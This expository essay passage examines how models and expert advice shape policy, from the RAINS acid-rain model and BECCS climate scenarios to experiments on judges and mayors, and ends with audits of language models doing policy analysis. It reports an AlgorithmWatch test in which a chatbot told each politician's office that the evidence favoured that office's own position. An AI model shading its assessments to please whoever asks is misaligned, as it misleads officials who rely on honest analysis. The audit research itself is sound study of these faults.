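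Amann and colleagues list this gap among the limitations that delegates recognised during the talks, and IIASA researchers had already explored what economic restructuring in eastern Europe might do to sulphur emissions. Users could enter a different energy forecast and run the model again, but they couldn't have the program compare a gas plant with a filter and choose the cheaper one. According to UNECE (1998), the United Nations body that hosted the talks, national energy projections were "at the basis" of the model. A government that supplied its own forecast therefore had some influence over the emissions from which the calculation started, which could affect the result.

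RAINS also put no money value on healthier forests or longer lives. Its developers thought such values too controversial to help countries agree, so negotiators had to choose the level of protection themselves. *Separating analysis from politics* (1999) finds that this did not remove the controversy. Critical loads contained many of the same uncertainties and political decisions as cost-benefit analysis, but people saw them as less value-laden. For example, Førsund notes that the critical load for a square usually left 5% of its ecosystem area unprotected. Choosing 5% rather than 1% is a judgement about how much damage is acceptable, but it reached ministers as part of a number on a map.

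### Who wanted the model's answer

Officials had a say in the model's use of cost minimisation. IIASA had experimented with fixing a budget and looking for the greatest environmental improvement, but consultations with officials favoured finding the lowest cost for a fixed target. Members of the European Parliament and others worried that uncertain data for a few sensitive grid squares could determine cuts across the continent. For later agreements, the developers let a country miss its limit in one place if it did better elsewhere. Users thus influenced the model that was shaping their options. *Integrated assessment models as a basis for air pollution negotiations* (Hordijk, 1995) draws a related distinction between the model as a tool and the wider process of assessment around it.

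Some governments gained more from this process than others. *Use of scientific inputs for environmental policymaking* (Castells and Funtowicz, 1997) draws on Spain's experience in the Oslo talks to argue that scientific tools are not simply neutral. Countries that had pushed for action early had the expertise and technology to work with such models, while latecomers often experienced the results as a constraint. IIASA's 2004 list of past funders includes public bodies in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Britain, as well as an oil industry organisation, but none in Spain. This suggests that the developers heard funders' questions most often, but it does not show that funders distorted the results. The institute drew staff and money from both sides of the Cold War, and negotiators compared its results with those of two other models.

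The RAINS model's effect on the treaty is clearer than any effect on air pollution. Wettestad (1996), in *Acid Lessons?*, studied earlier sulphur cuts in four countries and found that in Britain, the Netherlands and Norway most of them had causes outside environmental policy, including recession and a shift to natural gas. Much of the reduction came from changes in energy use, which RAINS took as given.

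### How carbon removal entered climate scenarios

Climate researchers use larger integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy, land use and the climate. They usually set a temperature limit and have the model find the cheapest way to stay within it over the century. From the mid-2000s, many of the solutions included bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, or BECCS. Plants take carbon dioxide from the air as they grow, a power station burns them, and equipment captures the gas and pumps it underground. If every step works, the process removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere.

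Three features of these models favour BECCS even if nobody involved prefers it, and one is the fixed limit. Suppose the world can emit another 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, currently emits 40 billion a year, and can cut that to zero in a straight line over 50 years. Emissions will total 1,000 billion tonnes, so a program that has to meet the limit must remove 600 billion tonnes or report no solution.

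Another is discounting, which gives future costs less weight than present ones. If cutting a tonne today costs $50 and removing a tonne in 55 years costs $200, a discount rate of 5% a year makes the future removal count as about $14, so the program puts off the cut. At 2%, it counts as about $67, so the program cuts now. Emmerling and colleagues (2019) ran this test on a full model in *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions*. Lowering the rate from 5% to 2% more than doubled the initial carbon price and more than halved the amount by which emissions temporarily exceeded the budget.

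Many scenarios had to meet their target only in 2100, so the world could exceed it in 2060 and come back down later. Rogelj and colleagues (2019), in *A new scenario logic for the Paris Agreement long-term temperature goal*, argued that this design built in a preference for late carbon removal. They proposed specifying when and at what level warming peaks, which would make any later removal a separate, visible choice.

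*Betting on negative emissions* (Fuss et al., 2014) examined 116 scenarios compatible with keeping warming below 2°C in the database for that year's report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and found that 101 relied on negative emissions, mainly through BECCS. *Duality in climate science* (Anderson, 2015) used a broader definition and counted 344 of 400. Both shares are close to 87%, but this agreement adds little, as with advisers who share a source. Both counts draw on the same database, and a much smaller number of models produced all those scenarios, with similar methods.

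Such counts also omit failed runs. The IPCC reported in 2014 that many models could not meet the 2°C goal when bioenergy or carbon capture was limited. A run that finds no solution adds no scenario to the database, so a high share of scenarios with BECCS partly reflects the omission of failed runs.

In the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C, pathways removed up to 8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2050 through bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). In 2024, the second *State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* report estimated that all novel methods, including BECCS, were actually removing about 1.3 million tonnes a year.

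### Exploring or recommending

In *The IPCC and the politics of anticipation* (2017), Silke Beck and Martin Mahony argue that pathways help bring about the futures they describe. They say the IPCC's use of BECCS made a speculative technology look like a normal part of climate policy before much public debate about it. In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (2020), Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson argue that since the 1990s, each new way of stating climate goals has developed together with new models and a new promised technology, and that these promises have repeatedly made delay easier to accept. This could happen without anyone planning the delay.

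Modellers answer that they use scenarios to explore what would follow from a set of assumptions, not to recommend a course of action. In *Cartography of pathways* (2015), Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-led the IPCC's 2014 work on cutting emissions, and Martin Kowarsch compared researchers to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. The reply has some force, because governments chose the temperature limits and asked the IPCC for the report on 1.5°C, and modellers also produced other routes. Van Vuuren and colleagues (2018) showed that changes in diet, lifestyle and technology could greatly reduce the need for BECCS, though not eliminate carbon removal altogether. One of the four pathways that the IPCC featured that year used no BECCS and relied on low energy demand.

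But modelling one option in detail influences policy even if the modellers have no preferred outcome. The modellers resemble the engineer who would have costed more buses if the minister had asked. Their low-demand pathways show that the models could produce other answers, but these pathways became prominent several years after scenarios with BECCS had filled the database.

Later research has challenged the models' assumptions about carbon storage. *A prudent planetary limit for geologic carbon storage* (Gidden et al., 2025) excludes places where storage would be risky and estimates that the world can prudently store about 1,460 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide underground. Using all of that capacity for carbon removal would lower global temperature by about 0.7°C. Models with nearly unlimited storage can produce pathways that reverse a larger overshoot, and adding the limit rules those pathways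 out.

It is harder to say how the scenarios affected policy. The Paris Agreement of 2015 calls for a balance between emissions and removals, which is consistent with the scenarios. But that language may instead reflect the carbon dioxide removed by forests, which governments had counted in climate agreements since the 1990s. A government that wanted to postpone cuts could cite a pathway with a lot of BECCS, but it might have found another excuse without one.

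### What the records can settle

Archives can establish the order of events. Dated requests, model versions and draft treaties can show who asked for a model run, what the model could compare at the time, and whether its numbers reappeared in the final text. Even basic facts about RAINS need checking against these records. Amann and colleagues measure the 60% gap from 1990, while Førsund measures it from 1980. Hordijk and Amann say 33 governments agreed to the 1994 protocol, while Wettestad counts 26 parties signing in Oslo.

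Private papers can help establish motives. If Delhi had told India's delegates to drop the $60 million fee before they saw the MIT results, the model would have served mainly to justify a decision already made. If the instructions changed afterwards and cited the results, the evidence of persuasion would be much stronger. The influence of climate scenarios is harder to trace because they reached every government through published reports, and few of the decisions they might have influenced have a single date or author.

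Unlike a human adviser's analysis, a model's can be rerun with an option that was originally left out, if researchers have the old program and data. Rerunning RAINS with gas plants as an option would show how much each country's target depended on leaving them out. It would not show whether ministers would have accepted the new targets. To learn that, researchers would need to compare many officials facing similar decisions, some with the analysis and some without it.

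## Statistical studies and experiments on officials who receive expert advice

Several research teams have made comparisons of this kind on smaller matters than treaties, such as court rulings, tax letters and city programmes, which come up often enough for researchers to count the outcomes. Some teams also chose by lottery which officials received the advice, which removes much of the guesswork about what officials would have done without it.

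### Judges who took an economics course

Between 1976 and 1998, American federal judges could spend two weeks at a beachside hotel learning economics, with all expenses paid. The legal scholar Henry Manne organised the course, and pro-business foundations and corporations supplied much of the money. The lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

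Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, tested whether the course changed how judges ruled. They used about 200,000 decisions by federal appeals courts and about a million criminal sentences from trial courts. The main analysis leaves out judges who never attended, because they differed from those who did. It compares the change in each judge's rulings after the course with the change among colleagues on the same court who went in other years. Suppose one judge votes against government agencies in 40% of cases before the course and 55% after it, while a colleague who has not yet gone moves from 42% to 44% over the same years. The estimated effect is 15 minus 2, or 13 percentage points.

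Two facts make this comparison fairly convincing. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so judges could not pick cases to suit their new views. For about a decade, the course also had more applicants than places and admitted judges in the order they applied, so the year a judge attended was partly luck.

After the course, judges were about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour agencies and the Environmental Protection Agency. Their opinions also used more economic language, measured by how close the wording was to terms such as "externality" and "transaction costs". The increase was about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move a typical opinion from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile. Judges did not use more statistical language, so they seem to have learned economic concepts more than economic methods.

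In the trial courts, the chance that a convicted defendant went to prison rose by about 6 percentage points, even though the course did not emphasise criminal law. Judges may have taken a general idea about incentives, that harsher penalties deter, and applied it to criminal cases.

The result on agencies is less secure than its size suggests. In some versions of the analysis, judges were already turning against the agencies in the three years before they attended the course, so judges who were becoming more critical of regulators may have signed up sooner. Most of the other checks remove this pattern, but Ash and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule it out. The effects on language and on agencies also disappear when the analysis gives equal weight to each case rather than to each judge's year. In a smaller sample of cases hand-coded by experts, the estimated shift towards conservative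 votes on economic matters ranges from 5 to 30 points, depending on the years included. Because the comparison judges eventually took the course too, the design cannot measure long-run effects.

Even so, this is some of the best evidence that expert ideas can influence decisions without experts campaigning for them, since no economist was advising the judges when they decided their cases. But the judges had also had two weeks of hospitality and good company, and the study cannot separate the effects of those from the effects of the lectures. The course was not free of aims, either. Manne once asked eleven large corporations for $10,000 each, stressing what the course could mean for antitrust law, and all eleven paid. The researchers found little clear effect on antitrust decisions, though with only about 100 usable cases they would have had trouble detecting one.

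Ash and colleagues cite similar findings from other research on judges and regulators. Adam Bonica and co-authors found that a Supreme Court justice's votes sometimes shift when the justice hires clerks with different politics. Another study found that utility regulators set prices closer to standard finance theory after a finance training programme.

### Governments that appoint economists

Chwieroth (2007), in *Neoliberal Economists and Capital Account Liberalization in Emerging Markets*, asks a similar question about whole governments. Many emerging economies had lifted controls on moving money across borders over the previous three decades, and Chwieroth links this to the neoliberal economists in those governments, whose training had taught them to favour free markets.

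This evidence is correlational and has the same weakness as the evidence on the Mediterranean ecologists, because a president who already wants to lift capital controls can appoint a finance minister who agrees. A cleaner test would study economists who took office for reasons unrelated to capital controls, such as a predecessor's sudden death.

### What Brazilian mayors did with research

In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing at random who received the advice. In late 2016, 1,818 Brazilian mayors in their sample attended a convention in Brasília. The researchers invited 881 of them to a 45-minute session about reminder letters to taxpayers. A local instructor described the letters and presented trials in which they had led more people to pay. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been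 invited phoned the town halls to ask whether they were sending reminders.

About 32% of the towns in the uninvited group were using the policy. Attending the session raised that figure by about 10 percentage points. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation itself raised it by about 4 points. The estimate for attendance is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. Reassuringly, answers from finance staff, who had not been invited, implied much the same effect as the mayors' answers.

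A mayor could have started sending reminder letters because the trials convinced him or because nobody had suggested letters to him before. In the second case, the session worked by introducing him to the idea, and the evidence may not have mattered. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and also that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. They reply that reminders were hardly unknown, since a third of the uninvited towns used them, but two-thirds did not. A third group of mayors, told about the letters but not about the trials, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

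### How far officials change their minds

In another experiment, the same team measured beliefs directly by asking 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own towns. Each official could then learn the result of a real trial and guess again. To see a result, they gave up an average of about $36 worth of the lottery tickets the researchers had given them.

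In the first round, officials moved on average about 37% of the way from their own guess to the trial's result. At that rate, an official who expected a gain of 10 points and then read about a trial that found 20 would end up at nearly 14. But about a quarter of officials did not move at all, 15% moved away from the result, and 13% overshot it. Some of this variation is probably an artefact, because officials could answer only in fairly coarse steps.

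Officials gave more weight to larger trials, but apparently not enough. The Colombian trial had almost 11 times as many participants as the Jamaican one. Under some simplifying assumptions, a perfectly rational reader would give it almost 11 times as much weight relative to his prior guess. The officials gave it 1.8 times as much. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville also found that participants at a World Bank workshop on evaluation, who read about a hypothetical study, reacted too little to how precise its result was. These participants moved further than the Brazilian officials, with the median participant going about halfway from the prior guess to the study's result. Unlike the Brazilian officials, they also responded more to good news about a programme than to bad news.

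In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of persuasion, a prosecutor could double the conviction rate even though the judge drew the right conclusion from whatever he showed her. Small trials produce more extreme results by chance than large ones. If officials give both nearly equal weight, an adviser can influence them simply by reporting the most striking small trials. An adviser who does this because striking results are easier to find, with no wish to influence anyone, will mislead them just as much.

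### Cities that did not use their own results

Brazilian mayors were hearing about other people's trials, but a government might take more notice of a trial it had run on its own residents. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 such trials, which 30 American cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that redesigns government letters and emails so that more people respond. A typical trial compared a city's usual letter about unpaid traffic fines with a simpler one and counted how many people paid within three months.

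The researchers contacted every department involved, so their sample includes the failures, unlike many collections of case studies. On average, the new wording raised the rate of the response the city wanted from about 15% to 17%. But cities kept using the tested wording after only 27% of the trials, and their decisions had little to do with the results. The rate was 30% when the wording had clearly worked and 25% when the estimated effect was negative. Adoption was higher after the trials with the largest effects (38%) than after those with the smallest (17%), but with so few trials that difference could be chance.

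Whether the city had already been sending the letter did predict adoption. Cities kept the change in 14 of the 21 cases where the trial reworded an existing communication, but in only 6 of the 52 where it created a new one, a gap of 55 percentage points. Academics and members of similar teams had forecast a gap of 11 points.

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to organisational inertia. If a letter already goes out every month, someone only has to change the text once. A new letter needs someone assigned to send it, and after the trial there usually wasn't anyone. When cities dropped a new communication, they sent nothing in its place. Printing costs don't explain the gap, because it was similar for online messages. Differences in how well cities are run don't explain it either, because the gap also appears within cities. Nor does forgetting seem to be the reason, since 14 of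 the 15 staff contacts who discussed the results years later remembered them correctly. However, trials weren't randomly assigned to use existing letters, so some other difference may contribute.

The researchers asked city employees what would help them adopt successful wording. The employees ranked getting higher priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom. The researchers estimated that the cities got about a third of the improvement they could have had by adopting everything that worked.

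The researchers also re-analysed the Brazilian data and found that the evidence was more persuasive in places that already sent taxpayers some kind of communication. This counts a little against the idea that mayors adopted the letters because the letters were new to them, although the researchers say another model could produce the same pattern.

Inertia limits expert influence unevenly. An adviser who rewrites a form that an office already uses can expect the change to last, but one who suggests something new may be ignored even when they are right and have good evidence. This fits Haas's claim that experts' influence lasts when it becomes part of an office's routine. It also suggests that advice will tend to change how governments do things more than which things they do.

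### Wording

In the usual experiment on framing, half the participants choose between saving 200 of 600 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The other half choose between losing 400 people for certain and a two-in-three chance of losing everyone. These are the same two options, but people tend to prefer the certain one when the question is about lives saved and the gamble when it is about lives lost.

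Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, ran similar experiments, adapted to development work, on staff of the World Bank and Britain's aid department. The wording also affected these staff, who prepare policy for a living. *The Biases of Policymakers*, a conference paper by the same team, reports the usual pattern, in which staff avoided risk when outcomes were described as gains and sought it when they were described as losses. Earlier spending on a project also influenced their decisions, and their prior beliefs affected how they read data. The Brazilian officials showed no such confirmation bias on average, perhaps because fewer of them had political convictions about test scores.

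Discussion reduced some of these errors. A World Bank brief describes a follow-up in which a small number of British aid staff answered the questions alone and then in pairs. Discussion made their reading of the data 12% more accurate and removed the effect of past spending, but it made no real difference to the effect of framing. The brief suggests this is because the framing question has no right answer, so neither partner could show the other a mistake. If so, a second opinion does little to correct the effect of framing when the second person has read the same briefing.

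Wording also mattered in a much larger experiment by Harvard's People Lab. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) surveyed 1,713 American local officials in November 2025. Each official saw four tables, each comparing two fictional programmes on 15 points, including results, cost, evaluation method and local politics. The researchers randomised the entries, then asked which programme, if either, the official would recommend. With enough tables, they could estimate how much each entry affected officials' recommendations.

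In the housing version, 6% of the fictional city's low-income families faced eviction, and the standard deviation across similar cities was 3%. A programme that lowered the rate to 4.5% therefore cut evictions by 1.5 percentage points, half a standard deviation, or 25%. The instructions gave officials enough information to convert between these equivalent measures. Yet across the survey, officials were over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when the table showed the effect as a percentage change than when it used either of the other two measures.

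The size of a programme's effect mattered most. Officials were 28 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with none. Whether the result came from a randomised trial or a focus group made no difference, and increasing the study from 20 to 5,000 participants added only about 3 points. Officials also rated programmes with large effects as better evaluated, though the researchers had assigned the evaluation methods at random. Favourable local politics added about 9 points compared with unfavourable politics, and a programme that could use existing processes gained about 5 points over one that needed new ones.

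Only 0.7% of the officials whom the researchers emailed took part, few of the participants held elected office, and their choices had no real consequences. The last limitation may be the most serious. Spohn's officials gave existing processes modest weight in the survey, but in the 73 city trials an existing letter made a difference of 55 points. The two measures differ, and only one comes from a randomised comparison, but they suggest that officials' survey choices can be a poor guide to what their offices later do.

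### Options that officials never see

Together, these studies show that information and wording can change what officials decide or recommend, and that habit often stops good evidence from changing what an office does. They provide much less evidence about what happens when an adviser's list of options leaves one out, as the engineer's list left out buses.

| Study | What differed | Estimated effect | What officials could choose from |
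|---|---|---|---|
| Ash and colleagues | Whether a judge had taken the course yet | About 16 points more votes against agencies | For or against the agency, as the case required |
| Hjort and colleagues | Invitation to a session on reminder letters | About 10 points more use of reminders among attenders | Anything, though the session may have added an option |
| DellaVigna and colleagues | Whether the letter already existed (not randomised) | 55 points more adoption | Wording that had passed checks for feasibility |
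| Banuri and colleagues | Gains or losses in the wording | More risk-taking when the wording stressed losses | The same options under either wording |
| Spohn and colleagues | Facts and wording about two programmes | 28 points for a large effect, over 10 for wording | Two programmes, or neither |

None of these studies deliberately gave some officials a longer list of options than others. The People Lab came closest to studying omission, because its tables sometimes left out a programme's cost or political context, but they never left out a programme.

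In several cases, somebody had also narrowed the options before the researchers began collecting data. The Behavioural Insights Team and city staff tested only wording that the city could plausibly adopt, after lawyers and communications staff had given their views. Hjort's team chose reminder letters partly because they were cheap and politically safe. These choices were sensible, but they mean that the data leave out a good deal of agenda-setting.

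Officials who are swayed by how an option is presented can presumably also be swayed by its omission, but the two effects could differ greatly in size. Suppose that, out of 100 transport ministers, 40 would choose a rush-hour charge if it were listed in neutral terms and 50 would choose it if the wording were flattering. The wording changes 10 decisions. If the charge is left off the list, and only 10 ministers think to ask about it and 8 of them choose it, the omission changes 32 decisions. If 80 ask and 38 choose it, the omission changes only 2. The effect of omission therefore depends on how hard ministers look beyond the list, and framing experiments can't show this because every option is already on the page, which leaves participants no reason to look.

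Claims about agenda-setting, including Haas's, assume that officials stop searching once they find an acceptable option. These studies did not test that assumption. It is plausible, and it fits the history of the models that left out gas plants and low-demand futures, but we cannot tell from that history how often officials would have added the missing option themselves, or chosen it if they had.

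A survey experiment could measure this fairly cheaply. Researchers would describe a traffic problem to several hundred officials and give one group a list of options that includes the charge, a second group the same list without it, and a third group no list. Everyone could add options or ask for more. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the omission. Comparing the second and third would show whether an incomplete list keeps officials from considering options they would have thought of on their own, in which case incomplete advice could be worse than none.

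Since surveys can mislead, researchers would then have to repeat the test on real decisions. Hiding a good option from a real minister would be hard to justify. But researchers could take briefings that departments had already written, find a workable option missing from each, and add it to a random half of the briefings.

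## Tests of what AI systems include and leave out in policy analysis

Researchers can test an AI model by giving it the same kind of policy question thousands of times and counting what it leaves out, without involving a minister. These models are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes an audit as querying an AI system repeatedly with controlled inputs and analysing the outputs, without inside access.

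Some auditors compare a model's answers with a human record, such as public comments on a proposed rule. Others reword a question and see whether the answer changes. Either method can reveal a skew without showing where it came from.

### Comments on American regulations

Before making a regulation, a US federal agency normally publishes a proposal, invites anyone to comment, and has to answer the significant comments. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collects 42.3 million such comments, sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. In a sample of 1,000 comments matched to final provisions, agencies had adopted the commenter's wording in about 11% of cases where they revised a provision and 26% where they added a new one.

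The test of AI models uses a much smaller set of 558 proposed rules, with 13,824 comments containing 43,371 claims. A claim is one specific point, such as that small manufacturers need more than 30 days to comply. The researchers counted near-identical letters from an organised campaign as one comment. They gave each model the provisions of a proposed rule and had it predict the claims commenters would make. Another model then judged whether each prediction matched the most similar human claims.

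The tests used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 from OpenAI, and two versions of Meta's Llama. All five date from 2024 or 2025, and the GPT-5 models ran on a low reasoning setting, so newer models might do better.

The study's main figure is that 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched something people had raised. This doesn't measure what the models left out, which depends on how many of the human claims they reproduced. They reproduced 27% to 40%, so even the best model missed about 60%.

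Some of that was unavoidable, because the models wrote about 25 to 55 claims per rule on average, while the public made 12,857 about one rule alone. More than half of the models' claims made a new point on a topic that commenters had discussed. Some of these may have been useful, like the ecologists' additions to the Mediterranean plan. The benchmark measures resemblance to the public's comments, not whether those comments were right.

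The kinds of argument differed more clearly.

| Share of claims | GPT-5-mini | Human commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural arguments | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Technical arguments | 16.9% | 22.1% |
| Legal arguments | 12.4% | 16.2% |
| Economic arguments | 5.1% | 13.6% |
| Arguments from values | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Arguments from personal experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Asked the agency to modify the rule | 85.9% | 43.8% |
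| Opposed the rule | 5.1% | 30.4% |

The last two rows matter most for which options get considered. An agency that relied on GPT-5-mini to anticipate objections would rarely hear that it should drop the proposal, much as the minister's list contained only different things to build. The researchers summarize the benchmark's question as how a rule should change, and that framing may itself invite amendments.

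The models also spread their comments thinly across 78% to 99% of a rule's provisions, whereas people commented on 46% and concentrated on a few of those. A model's list would give an official little idea of which provisions the public cared about.

### Whose side the models took

According to the study, models agreed with as much as 68% of the claims from government commenters and as little as 26% of those from labour unions. These figures come from different models, and the gap within any one model is smaller. Both percentages cover only cases where a model and a commenter addressed the same point and either agreed or disagreed, which was true of 21% to 33% of the models' claims.

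| Model | Agreement with government commenters | With industry | With labour unions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 59% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65% | 60% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 68% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 44% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 55% | 46% |

A low figure for unions could mean that the models lean against labour, or that most people disagree with what unions ask for. Three-quarters of union claims were about safety, compared with 14% of other groups' claims, and the models tended to side against safety claims whoever made them. Spangher and colleagues estimate that this explains about half of the gap.

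The researchers also looked for a human comparison. Other commenters on the same rule agreed with unions 67% of the time, but there were only six such cases. When the researchers instead used human claims about an agency's other rules, those claims agreed with union claims 14% of the time and with other groups' claims 23% to 36% of the time. In the main text, they conclude that models agree with labour even less than other commenters do, but in the appendix they conclude that, by these baselines, models are no more opposed to labour than other commenters are. The appendix is more convincing because six cases can't support the stronger claim. The researchers acknowledge, however, that they did not run the right test, which would need many more union claims about the same rules.

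The models reproduced the unions' points about as often as other groups' points, but contradicted them more often. An earlier version of the study had reported an imbalance in how often each group's points were matched, but the researchers found that their formula would have produced one even if the matches were random. After they corrected it, each group's share of the matched claims was within about 4% of what chance would give. Contradicting a point is a different fault from omitting it, because the official at least learns that there is a question to settle.

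A model also did the judging, and four other models confirmed only 18% to 33% of its verdicts that two claims opposed each other. Two alternative judges still ranked unions lowest, and a person who checked 52 pairs without seeing the verdicts agreed with 87% of them. The ranking of unions below other groups is therefore more reliable than any of the percentages.

### Asking a model to speak for someone else

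An obvious remedy is to ask for other points of view. In one test, each model wrote as seven kinds of commenter, including a union, a company and a private citizen. Pooling the results raised the share of human claims that GPT-5 covered from 38% to 60%. But GPT-5 also wrote about three times as many claims, and the share of its claims that matched a human one rose only from 18% to 20%.

Telling a model to write as a union made it hardly any more likely to raise the points that real unions had raised. The instruction changed which side the model took but left its material much the same. When GPT-5 was given facts from comments on other rules, a larger share of its claims (25%) matched something people had said, but the claims covered only 29% of what people had said. An official can get a broader list by asking for several perspectives, but would have to read three times as much text, most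 of which matches nothing the public said.

### Summaries of what people said

In the DOCKET test, the models had to generate the points themselves. A model that summarises comments has every point in its input, so any point missing from the summary is one the model left out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how 18 models summarised 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. The summaries systematically under-represented minority views.

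To score so many summaries, the researchers asked 4,500 other people to write down their own opinion and rate how well a summary represented it, then trained a small model to predict the ratings. The model's scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with the human ratings, which was much higher than for general-purpose models but too low to trust the score of a single summary. Averages over thousands of opinions are more reliable, as long as the model doesn't systematically underrate or overrate how well summaries represent minority views.

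Any summary leaves something out. Suppose 300 residents each submit a comment, and 270 want a bypass while 30 want more buses. A ten-sentence summary that covered the views proportionally would include one sentence on buses, but one that kept only the main themes might not mention them at all. In that case, the minister would do better to read ten comments at random, which would give about a two-in-three chance of seeing at least one that asked for buses.

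### Official reasons for Romanian laws

Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, compared AI answers with a different human record, the official memoranda that explain the reasons for Romanian law proposals. They gave six models 15 proposals without the memoranda, asked for the most likely explanation, and had another model score how close each answer came to the original. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-chat and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 4.6 out of 5, and three Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.

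The models did well on standard proposals, such as those that put a European Union directive into national law. For politically unusual proposals, they gave plausible reasons that had no basis in the official account. Claude Haiku 4.5 often identified the right kind of argument but got article numbers, dates or institutions wrong. Lucau and Voicu conclude that legislators should worry more about models' lack of local knowledge than about a stable ideological lean. That conclusion is reasonable but tentative, because the test covered only 15 proposals.

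GPT-5-mini and two of the Llama models were also in the DOCKET test, where they did much worse, partly because a general mark for closeness is easier to earn than a match on a specific point. The records also differ. A memorandum gives the case for a law, so a model can score 5 out of 5 without mentioning any reason to vote against it. The public comments included many reasons to oppose the rules, and these were among the things GPT-5-mini produced least.

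### Changes in wording

Comparing a model's answers with each other avoids having to choose a human record to measure them against. If two questions contain the same facts but get different answers, something other than the facts caused the difference.

AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* reports small tests using prompts that officials might write. In one, a policy analyst asked a chatbot for replies to two emails about regulating AI, each with an "evidence-based assessment" of whether the evidence favoured strong regulation. The emails came from the offices of Saskia Esken, a centre-left German politician, and Friedrich Merz, a centre-right one. The reply to Esken's office said the evidence better supported strong regulation, while the reply to Merz's office said it better supported caution, both with "medium" confidence.

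AlgorithmWatch, an organisation based in Germany and Switzerland, attributes this to the change of politician, but the emails also expressed different worries. Esken's office worried that weak rules would entrench large companies, while Merz's worried that sweeping rules would burden small ones, and the prompt asked the model to be as helpful as possible to the recipient. Swapping the names but not the worries would show how much each contributed. Either way, if an official mentions the boss's opinion, the model may present that opinion as a reading of the evidence.

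Another test is easier to interpret because only the source of an argument changed. A model rated a short case for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to an economic institute at a Swiss university, and at 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model's explanation was that the foundation was unlikely to hold such a view. That is a fair reason to doubt the attribution but a poor reason to lower the score of the argument. Many people would be more impressed by a case for nuclear power if it came from an opponent. AlgorithmWatch also found cases in which similar changes made no difference, and it did not try to measure how common the reversals are.

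Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, measured this for the gain and loss wording that also affected World Bank staff. They wrote 240 high-stakes decisions about health, money, careers and legal claims, and worded the odds in two ways, for example as a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of not succeeding. Across seven models, the recommendation changed between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32% of cases, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6%. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. That change could be enough for an official drawing up a shortlist to drop an option.

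Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers also repeated questions without changing them. In that part of the study, which covered three models, answers differed 7% of the time when the wording was identical and 34% of the time when it switched between gain and loss.

### Whether reasoning removes the effect

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, got more encouraging results for some models. They had 20 models choose between gambles. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were largely unaffected by whether the outcomes were gains or losses, or by which gamble came first. Conversational models were highly sensitive to both, and whether the outcomes were gains or losses affected them more than it affected the 360 people who took the same test. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in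 mathematical reasoning accounts for most of the difference between the two types.

But Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the steady reasoning models in that study, changed its recommendation in 33% of Zhang and colleagues' cases, and GPT-5 did so about as often. Differences between the tasks may explain the gap. A model choosing between two gambles can calculate which pays more on average and get the same result however the choice is worded. No such calculation can determine whether someone should accept a job with a 60% chance of working out, and in these cases the models could also reply "uncertain". Policy questions are usually more like the job question, so the result on gambles probably overstates how steady reasoning models would be as advisers.

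More information makes some models less sensitive to wording. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) asked six models to answer without extended reasoning. The models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the options were worded as losses than when they were worded as gains. In other runs, a model could first read up to four short cards about the options. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. The cards mostly counted against the risky option, so part of the improvement may have come from their content rather than from closer reading.

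The simplest and most effective remedy in these studies is to state both the chance of success and the chance of failure in every question. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the models' recommendation changed in only 7% of cases, about as often as when the same question was repeated. When they told the models to look past the framing, it changed in 23% of cases. A department could build the first remedy into its templates.

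### How alike the models are

An official who distrusts one model can ask another, but this helps much less if both have the same gaps, as with human advisers who trained at the same school. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) combined 212 political issues with 3,916 ways in which real users had asked for help with writing. The researchers ran a large sample of these requests on eight models from late 2024. They counted a stance, which could be neutral, as a model's default on an issue if at least half of its texts on that issue took it.

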